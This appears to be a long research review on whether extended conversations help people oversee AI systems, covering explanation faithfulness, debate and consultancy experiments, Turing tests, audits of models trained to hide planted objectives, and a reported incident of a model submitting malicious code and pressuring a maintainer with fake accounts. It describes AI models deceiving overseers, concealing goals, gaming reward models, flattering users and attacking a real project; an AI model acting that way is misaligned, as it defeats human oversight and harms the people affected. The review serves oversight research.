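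Researchers who study explanations of AI systems make a similar distinction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation plausible if it seems coherent to people, useful if it helps them achieve a goal, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output. An explanation can be clear and persuasive without being faithful, and may then give users unjustified confidence or hide how the model fails.

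In 2021, Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who were given explanations of an AI system. The participants, who had no technical training, saw explanations of individual predictions and had to work out from them how the system behaved in general. They felt they understood the system less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

Asking overseers to predict a model's next output is a stricter test than asking them for a rating, because the output shows whether they were right. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal asked people to predict what models would do with new inputs, with and without explanations. They compared five methods of explaining models that classified text or tables of data. Only two methods clearly helped, each in one kind of test. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would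 help.

Those explanations came from separate techniques applied to simpler models. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested explanations that language models wrote about their own answers. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both answers are correct. The models' explanations often led to wrong predictions like this, and the more plausible explanations were no more reliable. The models tested included GPT-4, so newer models may fail at a different rate.

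These studies support the distinction, but they concern explanations of single answers. An overseer in a long conversation sees many explanations and actions, and could notice when they do not match. To test whether the explanations help, researchers would need to compare these overseers with a second group that saw the same actions without the explanations. Otherwise, the researchers might credit the explanations for accurate predictions that anyone could make. Swann and Gill's participants, for example, described their roommates accurately just by knowing what students are like.

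The choice of test cases also affects whether an overseer notices that an explanation is false. Suppose the model in the earlier example actually refuses any request that contains the word "lock". If the word appears in most requests that could help a burglar and in few others, the stated reason and the real cause might lead to the same behaviour in 95 of every 100 requests. An overseer who believed the false explanation would then predict the model's behaviour correctly 95% of the time. Each correct prediction would make her more confident, and a longer conversation about ordinary requests would produce more of them. She would learn more from two requests for which the two explanations predict different responses, such as one for help with a jammed bicycle lock and one for help getting into a neighbour's house through a window.

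## Does questioning a chatbot longer help people tell whether it is right?

An overseer who asks a chatbot about contract law can press it for definitions, ask why it rejected the other option, or rephrase the question. Researchers can measure whether this helps if they know the right answer and she doesn't. Such experiments are part of research on scalable oversight, which covers methods intended to let people judge systems that know more than they do. Participants get questions that they can't reliably answer alone and that the model sometimes gets wrong, so they have to work out when to believe it.

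In an encouraging early study from 2022, Samuel Bowman and his collaborators had people chat with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions on factual subjects and questions about long texts. These people got more answers right than either people without the model or the model alone. They reported cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts, which Bowman's team suggested had helped.

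Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected a simpler explanation. Suppose someone knows the answers to 20 questions out of 100, and the model gets 70% right whatever the topic. If she answers those 20 herself and copies the model's answers to the other 80, she will get 20 + 56 = 76 right, beating the model without learning anything from questioning it. This works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

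### Longer conversations and wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in Bowman's data, which included a repeat of the experiment. They counted how many messages people had sent before settling on an answer.

| | Average messages before a right answer | Average messages before a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, original data | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| Factual questions, repeat | 3.61 | 5.80 |
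| Questions about texts, original data | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| Questions about texts, repeat | 4.35 | 4.59 |

On the factual questions, people who sent more than one message were less likely to be right than people who sent one or none. People who cleared the conversation and started again were also less likely to be right. Both patterns appeared in the original data and in the repeat, each with about 400 answers. The differences were not significant for the questions about texts.

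This doesn't show that asking more questions made anyone's judgment worse. People ask more when they are unsure, and they are often unsure because the question is hard. Suppose the number of messages has no effect on accuracy, but half the questions are easy and half are hard. People send three messages on the easy ones and get 85% right, and send seven on the hard ones and get 65% right. Right answers will then follow an average of 4.7 messages and wrong answers 5.8, which is almost exactly the gap in the original data.

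### Four hard questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions on subjects that participants knew little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The assistant was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers had already asked it every question, and they gave each participant three that it had answered correctly and one that it had not. They told participants only that it was right most of the time.

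Participants first gave a probability for each option. They then questioned the model, typically spending about seven minutes on each question, and gave their probabilities again. The instructions included tips from people who had done similar tasks, such as asking for specific facts before asking for the answer. Participants also read that the model tended not to contradict itself, and that they should clear the conversation several times. Clearing it was sensible because a reply that depends on earlier replies adds little new evidence.

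| | Before the conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the model's original answer | 53% | 81% |
| Probability given to the right answer | 52% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 71% |

The conversations raised participants' accuracy by 16 points, but participants would have done four points better if they had copied the model's original answers, which were right 75% of the time. That gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

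People learned something from talking with the model, because their confidence in its answer rose less when the answer was wrong. But it still rose. On average, someone who started out 50% confident in the model's answer would have ended at about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) got it right. Their overall accuracy implies that they also failed to accept about 18% of the model's right answers. Since there were three times as many right answers as wrong ones, only about 41% of their departures from the model were justified. (The true figure may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted an undecided 50% as wrong.) Random departures would have been justified 25% of the time, so participants had some ability to spot errors, but to beat the model they needed more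 than half of their departures to be right.

The researchers read those 72 conversations to see how people succeeded. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer this time, so participants had no error to catch. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions. Most of the rest were slips or lucky guesses.

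Long conversations might also help by improving the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 examples of each participant's questioning and had it imitate them on 72 new questions. The model normally got 75% of these questions right, but it got 84.9% right with examples from one participant whose conversations were particularly long. The researchers think the long exchanges helped by leading the model to reconsider its first answer, much as reasoning step by step often improves models' answers. But this was the best score among 192 participants, on only 72 questions, so it could easily have been luck.

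The link between long conversations and wrong answers in Bowman's study did not reappear in this experiment. That would be expected if the link arose because people in Bowman's study answered quickly when they already knew the answer, since people in this experiment seldom knew the answer beforehand. But people in both studies decided for themselves how long to continue, so this experiment can't show what effect seven more minutes would have had.

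### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first experiment had no way to check the model's claims elsewhere. In the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read a written answer from GPT-4 instead of talking with the model. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes per question, or roughly 16 hours in total, without using any other AI system. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. The freelancers gave probabilities before seeing the model's answer, after reading it and after their research.

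The research left people more confident in the model's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Final accuracy was 74%, no better than copying the model's answers.

As in the first experiment, people could partly tell good answers from bad ones. Between their first and last ratings, the odds they gave the model's answer grew by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check the answer. These suggestions made people slower to accept right answers but no slower to accept wrong ones. Specialists who reviewed the suggestions for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

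Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who checks five statements in a wrong answer and finds that four are true may feel reassured, even though the false one is the one that matters. An overseer can have the same bias even if she hasn't read the model's answer beforehand, because she can often guess it. For example, if she has to decide whether a model is truthful when it claims to share its developers' aims, she already knows the claim before she begins.

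But the experiment doesn't establish that seeing the answer first was the cause. GPT-4 probably went wrong on questions where the easiest evidence to find is misleading, and that evidence could also have misled people who never saw its answer. A larger comparison group could have settled this, but only ten people researched the questions without the model's help. They averaged 73%, almost the same as the others, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. The model's answers may have helped the weakest researchers and hindered the strongest, though ten people are too few to be sure.

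### A conversation compared with a bare answer

Nobody has randomly assigned people to longer and shorter conversations about questions like these, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* comes closer than most studies. In one of its four experiments, researchers randomly assigned 420 students either to talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes or to see a single message giving its answer without reasons. The last question was the one each student had already answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always supported the wrong option. It persuaded 42% of the students who talked with it and 17% of those who saw only the message.

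By itself, this suggests that conversation makes people easier to mislead. The first four questions make that conclusion less certain, because the assistant answered all four correctly for some students and all four incorrectly for others. The table covers students who disagreed with the assistant at first and never learned the correct answers.

| | Switched to the assistant's answer when it was right | Switched to the assistant's answer when it was wrong |
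|---|---|---|
| Single message | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

Conversation made the assistant more persuasive whether it was right or wrong, but much more so when it was right. If the assistant were right in half of these disagreements, students who started at 50% accuracy would end at about 67% after conversations and 47% after single messages. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it does not separate the effect of an assistant's record from the effect of its current answer being true. Still, it is some of the best evidence that talking with a chatbot can improve a person's judgment.

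The students already felt fairly sure about these questions. In the first experiment, the researchers gave each student a final question that the student felt unsure about, and had the assistant argue against the student's answer whether or not it was right. Confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Zero on this confidence scale meant complete uncertainty between two options, so these ratings correspond to expecting to be right about 60% and 88% of the time. On that reading, overconfidence grew from about 10 points to about 41. Students might have felt somewhat surer on a second attempt anyway, but that could hardly explain so large a rise. The five conversations averaged only 1.2 minutes.

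In the four experiments combined, the AI assistants had almost no advantage in arguing for the truth when the person was 50% confident beforehand, and an advantage of about 17 percentage points when the person was 90% confident. Most of the difference arose because people who were right at the start and sure of it were harder to talk out of their answer. Some knowledge of the subject probably makes it easier to notice a bad argument.

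The assistants made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer, and in 7% of those in which they defended a right one. Someone who could recognise the false statements would have had strong evidence in almost every conversation about whether the assistant was right, but most participants had no way to recognise them.

More contact with the assistant did not help students notice when it was wrong. Some students had four conversations in which the assistant was wrong every time, but nobody told them so. In the fifth, it changed their answer 89% of the time, compared with 90% for an assistant that had been right every time. The number of messages also had little to do with whether the assistant persuaded people. In one experiment, longer conversations were slightly less persuasive, and in two others, length and persuasion were unrelated. These conversations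 were only about six messages long, so we can't infer much from them about hour-long ones.

The comparison with a single message also does not show which part of a conversation persuades people. A conversation adds reasons as well as a chance to ask questions, and a written explanation can raise confidence on its own. In 2024, Akbir Khan and his collaborators found little difference between judges who could question an AI adviser and judges who only read its argument. If that holds more widely, the reasons may matter more than the questioning.

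### One adviser or two

The assistant in those experiments defended an answer the researchers had assigned to it. In this setup, called consultancy, one AI adviser argues for an answer and a human judge decides whether to believe it. In most versions the adviser argues for the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. The main alternative is debate, in which two AI advisers argue for opposite answers. Researchers hope that each adviser will point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed.

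Early results were mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and her collaborators found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and his collaborators found that debate worked better than consultancy when the advisers could see a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Khan's group found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate because the consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. That same year, Zachary Kenton and his collaborators used weaker language models as judges instead of people. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently make them more accurate than answering the question directly.

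Recchia and colleagues tried a very short form of debate in their first experiment. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. These participants then moved less towards the model's original answer than the others did. Someone starting at 50% would have ended at about 74% after reading the arguments, compared with 83% without them. Those who read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the groups' improvements did not differ significantly.

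Yet the people who read both arguments had Brier scores about 14% worse. Those who had not read the arguments trusted the model more strongly, and this usually helped them because the model was right three times out of four. Good calibration on a set of mostly right answers can therefore come from deference, and it would disappear if the model became less reliable. Reading both arguments is better if an undetected error does much more harm than an unnecessary doubt.

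A larger and more recent test favours debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one. Before choosing again, some read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, which each wrote three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy for three rounds.

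| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioning one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Questioning a single adviser made people more confident but no more accurate. After debates, however, people's more confident judgments were more likely to be right. In a larger sample that also included people who were about to discuss the debate in groups, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75 out of 100 confidence.

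The advantage of debate is less certain than it appears in the table. The people who read debates started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. The groups ended about nine points apart, which could be due to chance with only 80 to 90 people in each. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

One study found that discussing answers after a debate did not make people more accurate. Small groups talked over their answers for three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

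*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports similar results for claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views who answered wrongly both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% under consultancy and 9.9% under debate.

These results probably exaggerate how badly an overseer would do with an ordinary chatbot, which usually gives the answer it favours instead of one a researcher assigned. When Recchia and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a scalable oversight method than by consulting a leading model that had chosen its own answer. Carro and colleagues' experiment didn't make this comparison, because its advisers argued for assigned statements.

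### Warmth and flattery

Both a chatbot's manner and its arguments can affect people's judgment. In *The Decision to Verify*, researchers randomly assigned 199 people to a warm or a neutral chatbot. Each person answered six factual questions, such as which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. The chatbot answered three of them correctly. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

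People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Being able to check the answers did not prevent this, because whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and not on the answer itself. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Consulting a second AI system was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web searches were not. The study used only six questions, so the size of the warmth effect may depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

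Flattery seems to have a similar effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an assistant's odds of winning the person over were about 2.5 times as high when its first message contained flattery. The researchers controlled for how strongly the person disagreed in their opening message, but they did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

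A long conversation gives a chatbot more chances to be warm and flattering and the user more time to grow fond of it, which could make its errors harder to spot. Neither study tested this, and some people may find constant praise suspicious.

### Stronger models

Nearly all of these experiments used models far weaker than current ones. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so high confidence in their answers is more often justified.

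*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, and discussed them with a chatbot for up to nine rounds each. The chatbot was almost always right, because the researchers had tested it beforehand and removed every item it misjudged. People's accuracy rose by 21% during the conversations. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15.3% lower than at the start, so they had benefited from its answers without learning to judge the items themselves.

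A better model also makes it harder for people to improve on its answers. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants avoided 38% of the model's errors and failed to accept 18% of its right answers. If people did the same with a model that was right 95% of the time, their accuracy would be about 80%. That is 15 points below the model's own accuracy, compared with four points in the experiment, even though their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had not changed. In practice, they would probably learn to overrule the model less often, and would then miss a larger share of its errors.

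Those errors may also be harder to find. The participants who caught GPT-3.5's mistakes often did so by getting it to contradict itself, which would not work on a model that is consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up a false position that the researchers had told it to defend. This happened in 1.9% of these conversations on a person's first question and 13.3% on the fifth, so longer contact helped expose it. GPT-5, used in the last experiment, never gave up its position in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 gave way most often, but GPT-4.5 had still given up 4.6% of its false positions on the remaining questions.

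## Does a longer conversation show what kind of system one is dealing with?

Before a company releases a model, an overseer may have to judge its character as well as its answers. Researchers can seldom check whether judgments of character are correct, but they can check the judgments people make in Turing tests, where the task is to tell a person from a machine. They have run these tests with conversations lasting 20 seconds to 100 minutes.

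### Conversation length in Turing tests

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators exchange typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then pick the person. The first games were limited to five minutes, and a typical conversation had eight messages. Five minutes might be too short to judge anyone, so Jones and Bergen later ran games that all lasted 15 minutes, in which a typical conversation had 22 messages.

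The table shows how often people recruited on the same online platform picked the real person. In these games, the language models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

| AI system | Accuracy, 5-minute games | Accuracy, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 73% | 83% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 35% | 44% |
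| GPT-4.5 | 24% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | 41% |

Even with 15 minutes to talk, people did no better against LLaMa or GPT-5 than the 50% expected from guessing, and those who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

Still, people correctly identified ELIZA and LLaMa as machines about ten percentage points more often in the longer games. Either difference alone could easily be chance, but both together are less likely to be. Jones and Bergen did not randomly assign people to the two lengths, so the people in the longer games may just have been better at the task. If the extra ten minutes did help against LLaMa, people still misjudged it slightly more than half the time, down from two times out of three.

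Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, suggest that short time limits may explain why models have passed Turing tests. They set no limit, and 36 of their 37 interrogators recognised GPT-4-Turbo, after about 14 minutes on average. But the length of a game did not significantly predict whether the verdict was correct. As a benchmark, interrogators also tried to tell a woman from a man pretending to be one. Those games lasted 24 minutes on average, and only 16 of 37 interrogators were right. As in Bowman's study, people may have gone on longer because the task was hard.

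GPT-4-Turbo may also have been easy to spot. Temtsin and colleagues told it to play a student who made grammatical mistakes, but to answer in formal language and in no more than two sentences. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, people recognised a related model, GPT-4o, almost 80% of the time when it wasn't told to play a character. The choice of model and instructions could therefore explain much of the result, whatever the time limit.

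*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) compared two-minute and five-minute tests of a small model. In the shorter test, 68% of people recognised the model, and in the longer one 93% did. When the model was told to imitate a human, the figures were 44% and 71%. Each group had only 29 to 41 people, but the differences are large.

However, they may have little to do with the three extra minutes. People in the longer test talked with a real person alongside the model, could earn a bonus, and had to pass a quiz on the instructions. The scores also measure different things. Everyone in the short test was talking with the model, so a participant who trusted every stranger would have scored 0%, and one who trusted nobody 100%. In the longer test, participants had to choose between two chats, so general trust or suspicion would not have affected their scores.

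The longest games were played in Finland. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave 36 people as much time as they wanted to tell another participant from ChatGPT 5.2. They expected Finnish to reveal the model, because models train on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges typically asked only five questions, partly because they were answering someone else's questions at the same time.

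The judges gave a verdict after each question and another at the end. Segersven and Henttonen counted a verdict as undecided if the judge gave it the lowest confidence rating.

| | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each question (178 verdicts) | 37% | 39% | 24% |
| At the end (36 verdicts) | 47% | 44% | 8% |

Far fewer judges were undecided at the end, but the decided verdicts were still right only about half the time (49% after each question and 52% at the end). The 36 final verdicts are too few to rule out a real improvement. Even so, the study is one of the few direct observations of people becoming surer about an AI system during a conversation without clearly becoming more accurate.

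The judges often relied on misleading cues. Half of them began with language, such as slang, typing errors and missing commas, and verdicts based on language were wrong more often than right. Judges did somewhat better when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories, feelings and tastes. But those who relied on these signs at least once were less confident at the end than those who never did.

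Jones and Bergen also found that interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, and least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen did not assign these approaches at random, so skilled interrogators may simply have preferred the better ones. Still, a model has been trained on many descriptions of falling in love, so ten more questions on the subject will probably not reveal that it is a machine.

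### People who only read or listen

Length has not clearly helped people who read or listen to other people's conversations either. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one written by a language model. The researchers expected longer discussions to be easier to judge because the model would have more chances to contradict itself or drift off topic.

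Participants were right 61% of the time overall, and their accuracy did not rise significantly with the length of the discussion. It was highest for discussions of eight comments and close to chance for those of 16. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that readers may lose focus in long threads. But only accuracy at eight comments differed significantly from accuracy at one comment, so the later decline may not be real.

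Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, had 397 people judge recordings of spoken conversations, most between 20 and 60 seconds long. The speaker they judged was a person, an AI speech system or a synthetic voice reading a script. Length had no significant effect on accuracy for any of the three kinds of speaker.

In longer recordings, though, listeners correctly identified people slightly more often and both kinds of machine slightly less often. This would happen if listeners became more likely to answer "human" the longer they listened. None of these trends is statistically significant by itself, and a minute is too short to test the idea properly.

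Longer conversations might fail to help because they contain no further evidence, or because people don't use the evidence they contain. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave software 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, picked the human 89% of the time, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 picked the human 78% of the time. The human judges were right about only 55% of these pairs, so the transcripts contained good evidence that people missed.

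Longer conversations did not reliably help the software either, although few of them were very long. The best judges also had weaknesses. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which does not write like a modern language model. Claude Opus 4.6 always recognised ELIZA, but its accuracy fell from 96% to 59% when the AI system was playing a character.

### Searching for a planted objective

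A model in a Turing test hides that it is a machine. Overseers usually know they are dealing with a machine, but worry that it may be hiding its objective. Researchers can score people's judgments about hidden objectives by planting one in a model and asking others to find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and his collaborators trained a model to exploit errors in the automated system that scored its answers. For example, the model had learned that the system gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate even where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective, then asked four teams to investigate. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

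One team's failure is weak evidence about conversation in general, and the other three teams had both kinds of extra access, so their success doesn't show which kind mattered more. Still, the fourth team was in much the same position as an overseer who has only a chat window. Such an overseer might notice the chocolate and think it an amusing quirk, without guessing that it and several other oddities came from the same objective.

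Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, an AI agent (Claude Haiku 4.5), could write about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before naming up to ten suspicions. It succeeded if any of them was right.

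| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that wrote varied passages of text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus the results of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus adjustments to the target's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

When the investigator had to write the passages itself, it did no better than with conversation alone. The second model seems to have helped by supplying a wider range of material.

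Access to internals helped only with some models. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. Five tools for examining or adjusting internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and the passages written by the second model also helped much less with those models. Real models may be more likely to pick up bad habits from behaviour that training rewarded than from documents about the habits, so the harder cases, the models that learned from conversations, may be more realistic.

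Results for conversation alone varied widely around the average, depending on the behaviour. The investigator found a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. It reliably found flattery and self-promotion because the models showed both in ordinary replies. A model with a secret loyalty may show it only when a particular subject comes up.

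Sheshadri and colleagues found that useful evidence did not always lead to success. The agent sometimes underused a good tool, failed to separate signal from noise, or never formed the right hypothesis from what it had seen. The Turkish students who learned the half-time scores had a similar problem.

The investigator was an AI agent, and people might do better or worse. Every investigation also had the same limit on conversation, so the results don't show what twice as much would have achieved.

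### What a model says and what it does

An overseer can also ask a model directly how it would behave. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a case where the answers were a poor guide. During one of its tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

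The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the institute asked the model separately, it often said attacking would be harmful.

This model could evidently give sensible opinions about cyberattacks and still carry one out. An overseer who discussed ethics with it for three hours might have heard many such opinions and taken them as evidence of what it would do. They would have had some value, since a model that defended cyberattacks would be more worrying. But beyond a certain point, more of them would have shown only that the model could recognise harm when someone asked about it.

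The scenario was unusual because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because they had better dispositions or because they recognised the test.

### When good and bad systems talk alike

Bayes' rule shows how much an overseer should learn from a conversation. The odds that a model is bad, after she has read what it wrote, are

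odds before × (probability of this conversation from a bad model / probability of this conversation from a good model)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a bad model writes exactly what a good one would whenever someone is observing it, the ratio is 1 for every message, and multiplying the odds by 1 never changes them. If, before the conversation, she thought there was a 10% chance that the model was bad, she should think the same after three hours.

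A longer conversation is more informative if bad models sometimes visibly misbehave. The table assumes that she starts at 10%, that good models never misbehave, that messages are independent, and that every message she reads is fine.

| How often a bad model misbehaves in conversation | Chance that the model is bad after 20 messages | After 200 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 10% |
| Once in 1,000 messages | 9.8% | 8.3% |
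| Once in 20 messages | 3.8% | Less than 0.001% |

For example, a model with a 5% chance of misbehaving in each message has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of behaving well for 20 messages. If the odds that a model is of this kind start at 1 to 9, they fall to 0.36 to 9 after 20 messages without misbehavior, which is a probability of 3.8%.

A longer conversation reveals a lot about a model that misbehaves often, but almost nothing about one that misbehaves rarely or hides it. The overseer can't tell which row of the table applies, because she sees 200 good messages in every case. If she assumes that a bad model would have misbehaved by now, she will become almost certain that this one is good. Even a careful overseer would learn less than the table suggests, because messages in one conversation provide overlapping evidence.

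A ratio of exactly 1 is a simplification. Hager and colleagues' results show that models can leave traces that software detects but people miss, and deceptive models might leave traces too. But an overseer who relies on her own impression benefits only from the traces she notices.

An overseer's impression that she is talking to a person can be evidence that she is not. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was playing a young person. The model matched their idea of what people are like better than most people did. Anyone who knew that figure, and knew that one of the two parties was GPT-4.5, should have concluded that the one that seemed more human was probably the machine.

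Similarly, a dishonest model might seem more candid than an honest one if it wrote more about its own limits and admitted more small mistakes. A longer conversation would give an overseer more of these apparent signs of honesty, and if she relied on them, she would become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### A subject that responds to its judge

Unlike Joseph Kidd's case history, which was the same for every reader, a chatbot's replies depend on everything earlier in the conversation, including the overseer's own messages. If she writes formally, the chatbot may become formal too, and if she reveals what she hopes to find, the chatbot may produce it.

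Shomik Jain and collaborators at MIT and Penn State studied two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, they report that models tended to agree with users more when they had information from those users' earlier conversations. An overseer who has talked with a model for hours may therefore be judging a more agreeable version of it than a new user would see. She may also mistake its growing agreement for evidence that it shares her values.

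Instructions from a developer can change a model's apparent character even more. When GPT-4.5 had no character to play and its instructions were mostly just to convince people that it was human, interrogators took it for the human in 36% of games, half as often as when it had a character. An overseer who talks with a model under one set of instructions learns little about how it would seem under another.

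A single conversation also usually covers few subjects. If a hidden behaviour appears on 5% of subjects, a conversation about one subject has a 5% chance of revealing it, whether it lasts 20 messages or 200. Thirty short conversations on unrelated subjects would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰). Yet the overseer could easily be more confident after the long conversation, because she would remember it as one rich encounter.

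Training adds a further difficulty because it relies partly on people's ratings of a model's answers, which reward answers that seem right as well as answers that are right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and collaborators asked people to check a model's answers from before and after this kind of training, within a time limit. The training made the model better at convincing people that its answers were correct but no better at the tasks, and people approved wrong answers more often.

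Those models are now old, and current ones are right far more often, but developers still want people to like their models' answers. An overseer who forms a good impression of a model may be responding to qualities that training has strengthened, whether or not the model deserves her trust.

A chatbot does not necessarily become more persuasive the longer people talk with it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested gradual persuasion with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their opinions moved by the equivalent of only one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 21 points.

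The small effect is good evidence that exposure alone does not sway people much, at least on political questions. Velez and colleagues measured opinions about a policy, not trust in the chatbot, so the result doesn't rule out that trust grew. An overseer also spends the whole conversation on the question she has to decide, which is more like the open conversation that moved people by 21 points than like hearing an occasional argument while using a chatbot for other things.

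### What only a long conversation can reveal

Some faults appear only in long conversations. In February 2023, during a conversation of about two hours, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five exchanges. Someone who had asked the chatbot for a few recipes and film recommendations would have had no reason to expect this behavior.

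A model's accuracy can also change as a conversation gets longer, and the effect differs between models. Testers who ask each question in a new conversation will miss such changes. People sometimes talk with chatbots for hours, so an overseer needs to know how a model behaves by then, and she can find out only by holding or reading long conversations.

A longer conversation can also put a model under pressure. This happened with GPT-4.5, but not GPT-5, when each had false positions to defend. An overseer is more likely to find a contradiction by asking about earlier claims in a new way than by asking the model to repeat them.

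*AuditBench* offers some evidence that conversations of several turns reveal certain faults. One is the tendency to defer to users under pressure, which a model can't show until someone has disagreed with it. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the automated tests were conversations in which another AI system probed the model over several turns. The investigator found this tendency in 41 of 64 attempts when it had the results of these tests, compared with 17 when it had only its own conversations.

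But the test results made the investigator worse at finding the animal-welfare behaviour, with 37 successes instead of 60. Most of the tests involved dramatic opportunities for sabotage, where that behaviour was unlikely to appear.

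## What follows for oversight that relies on people reading transcripts?

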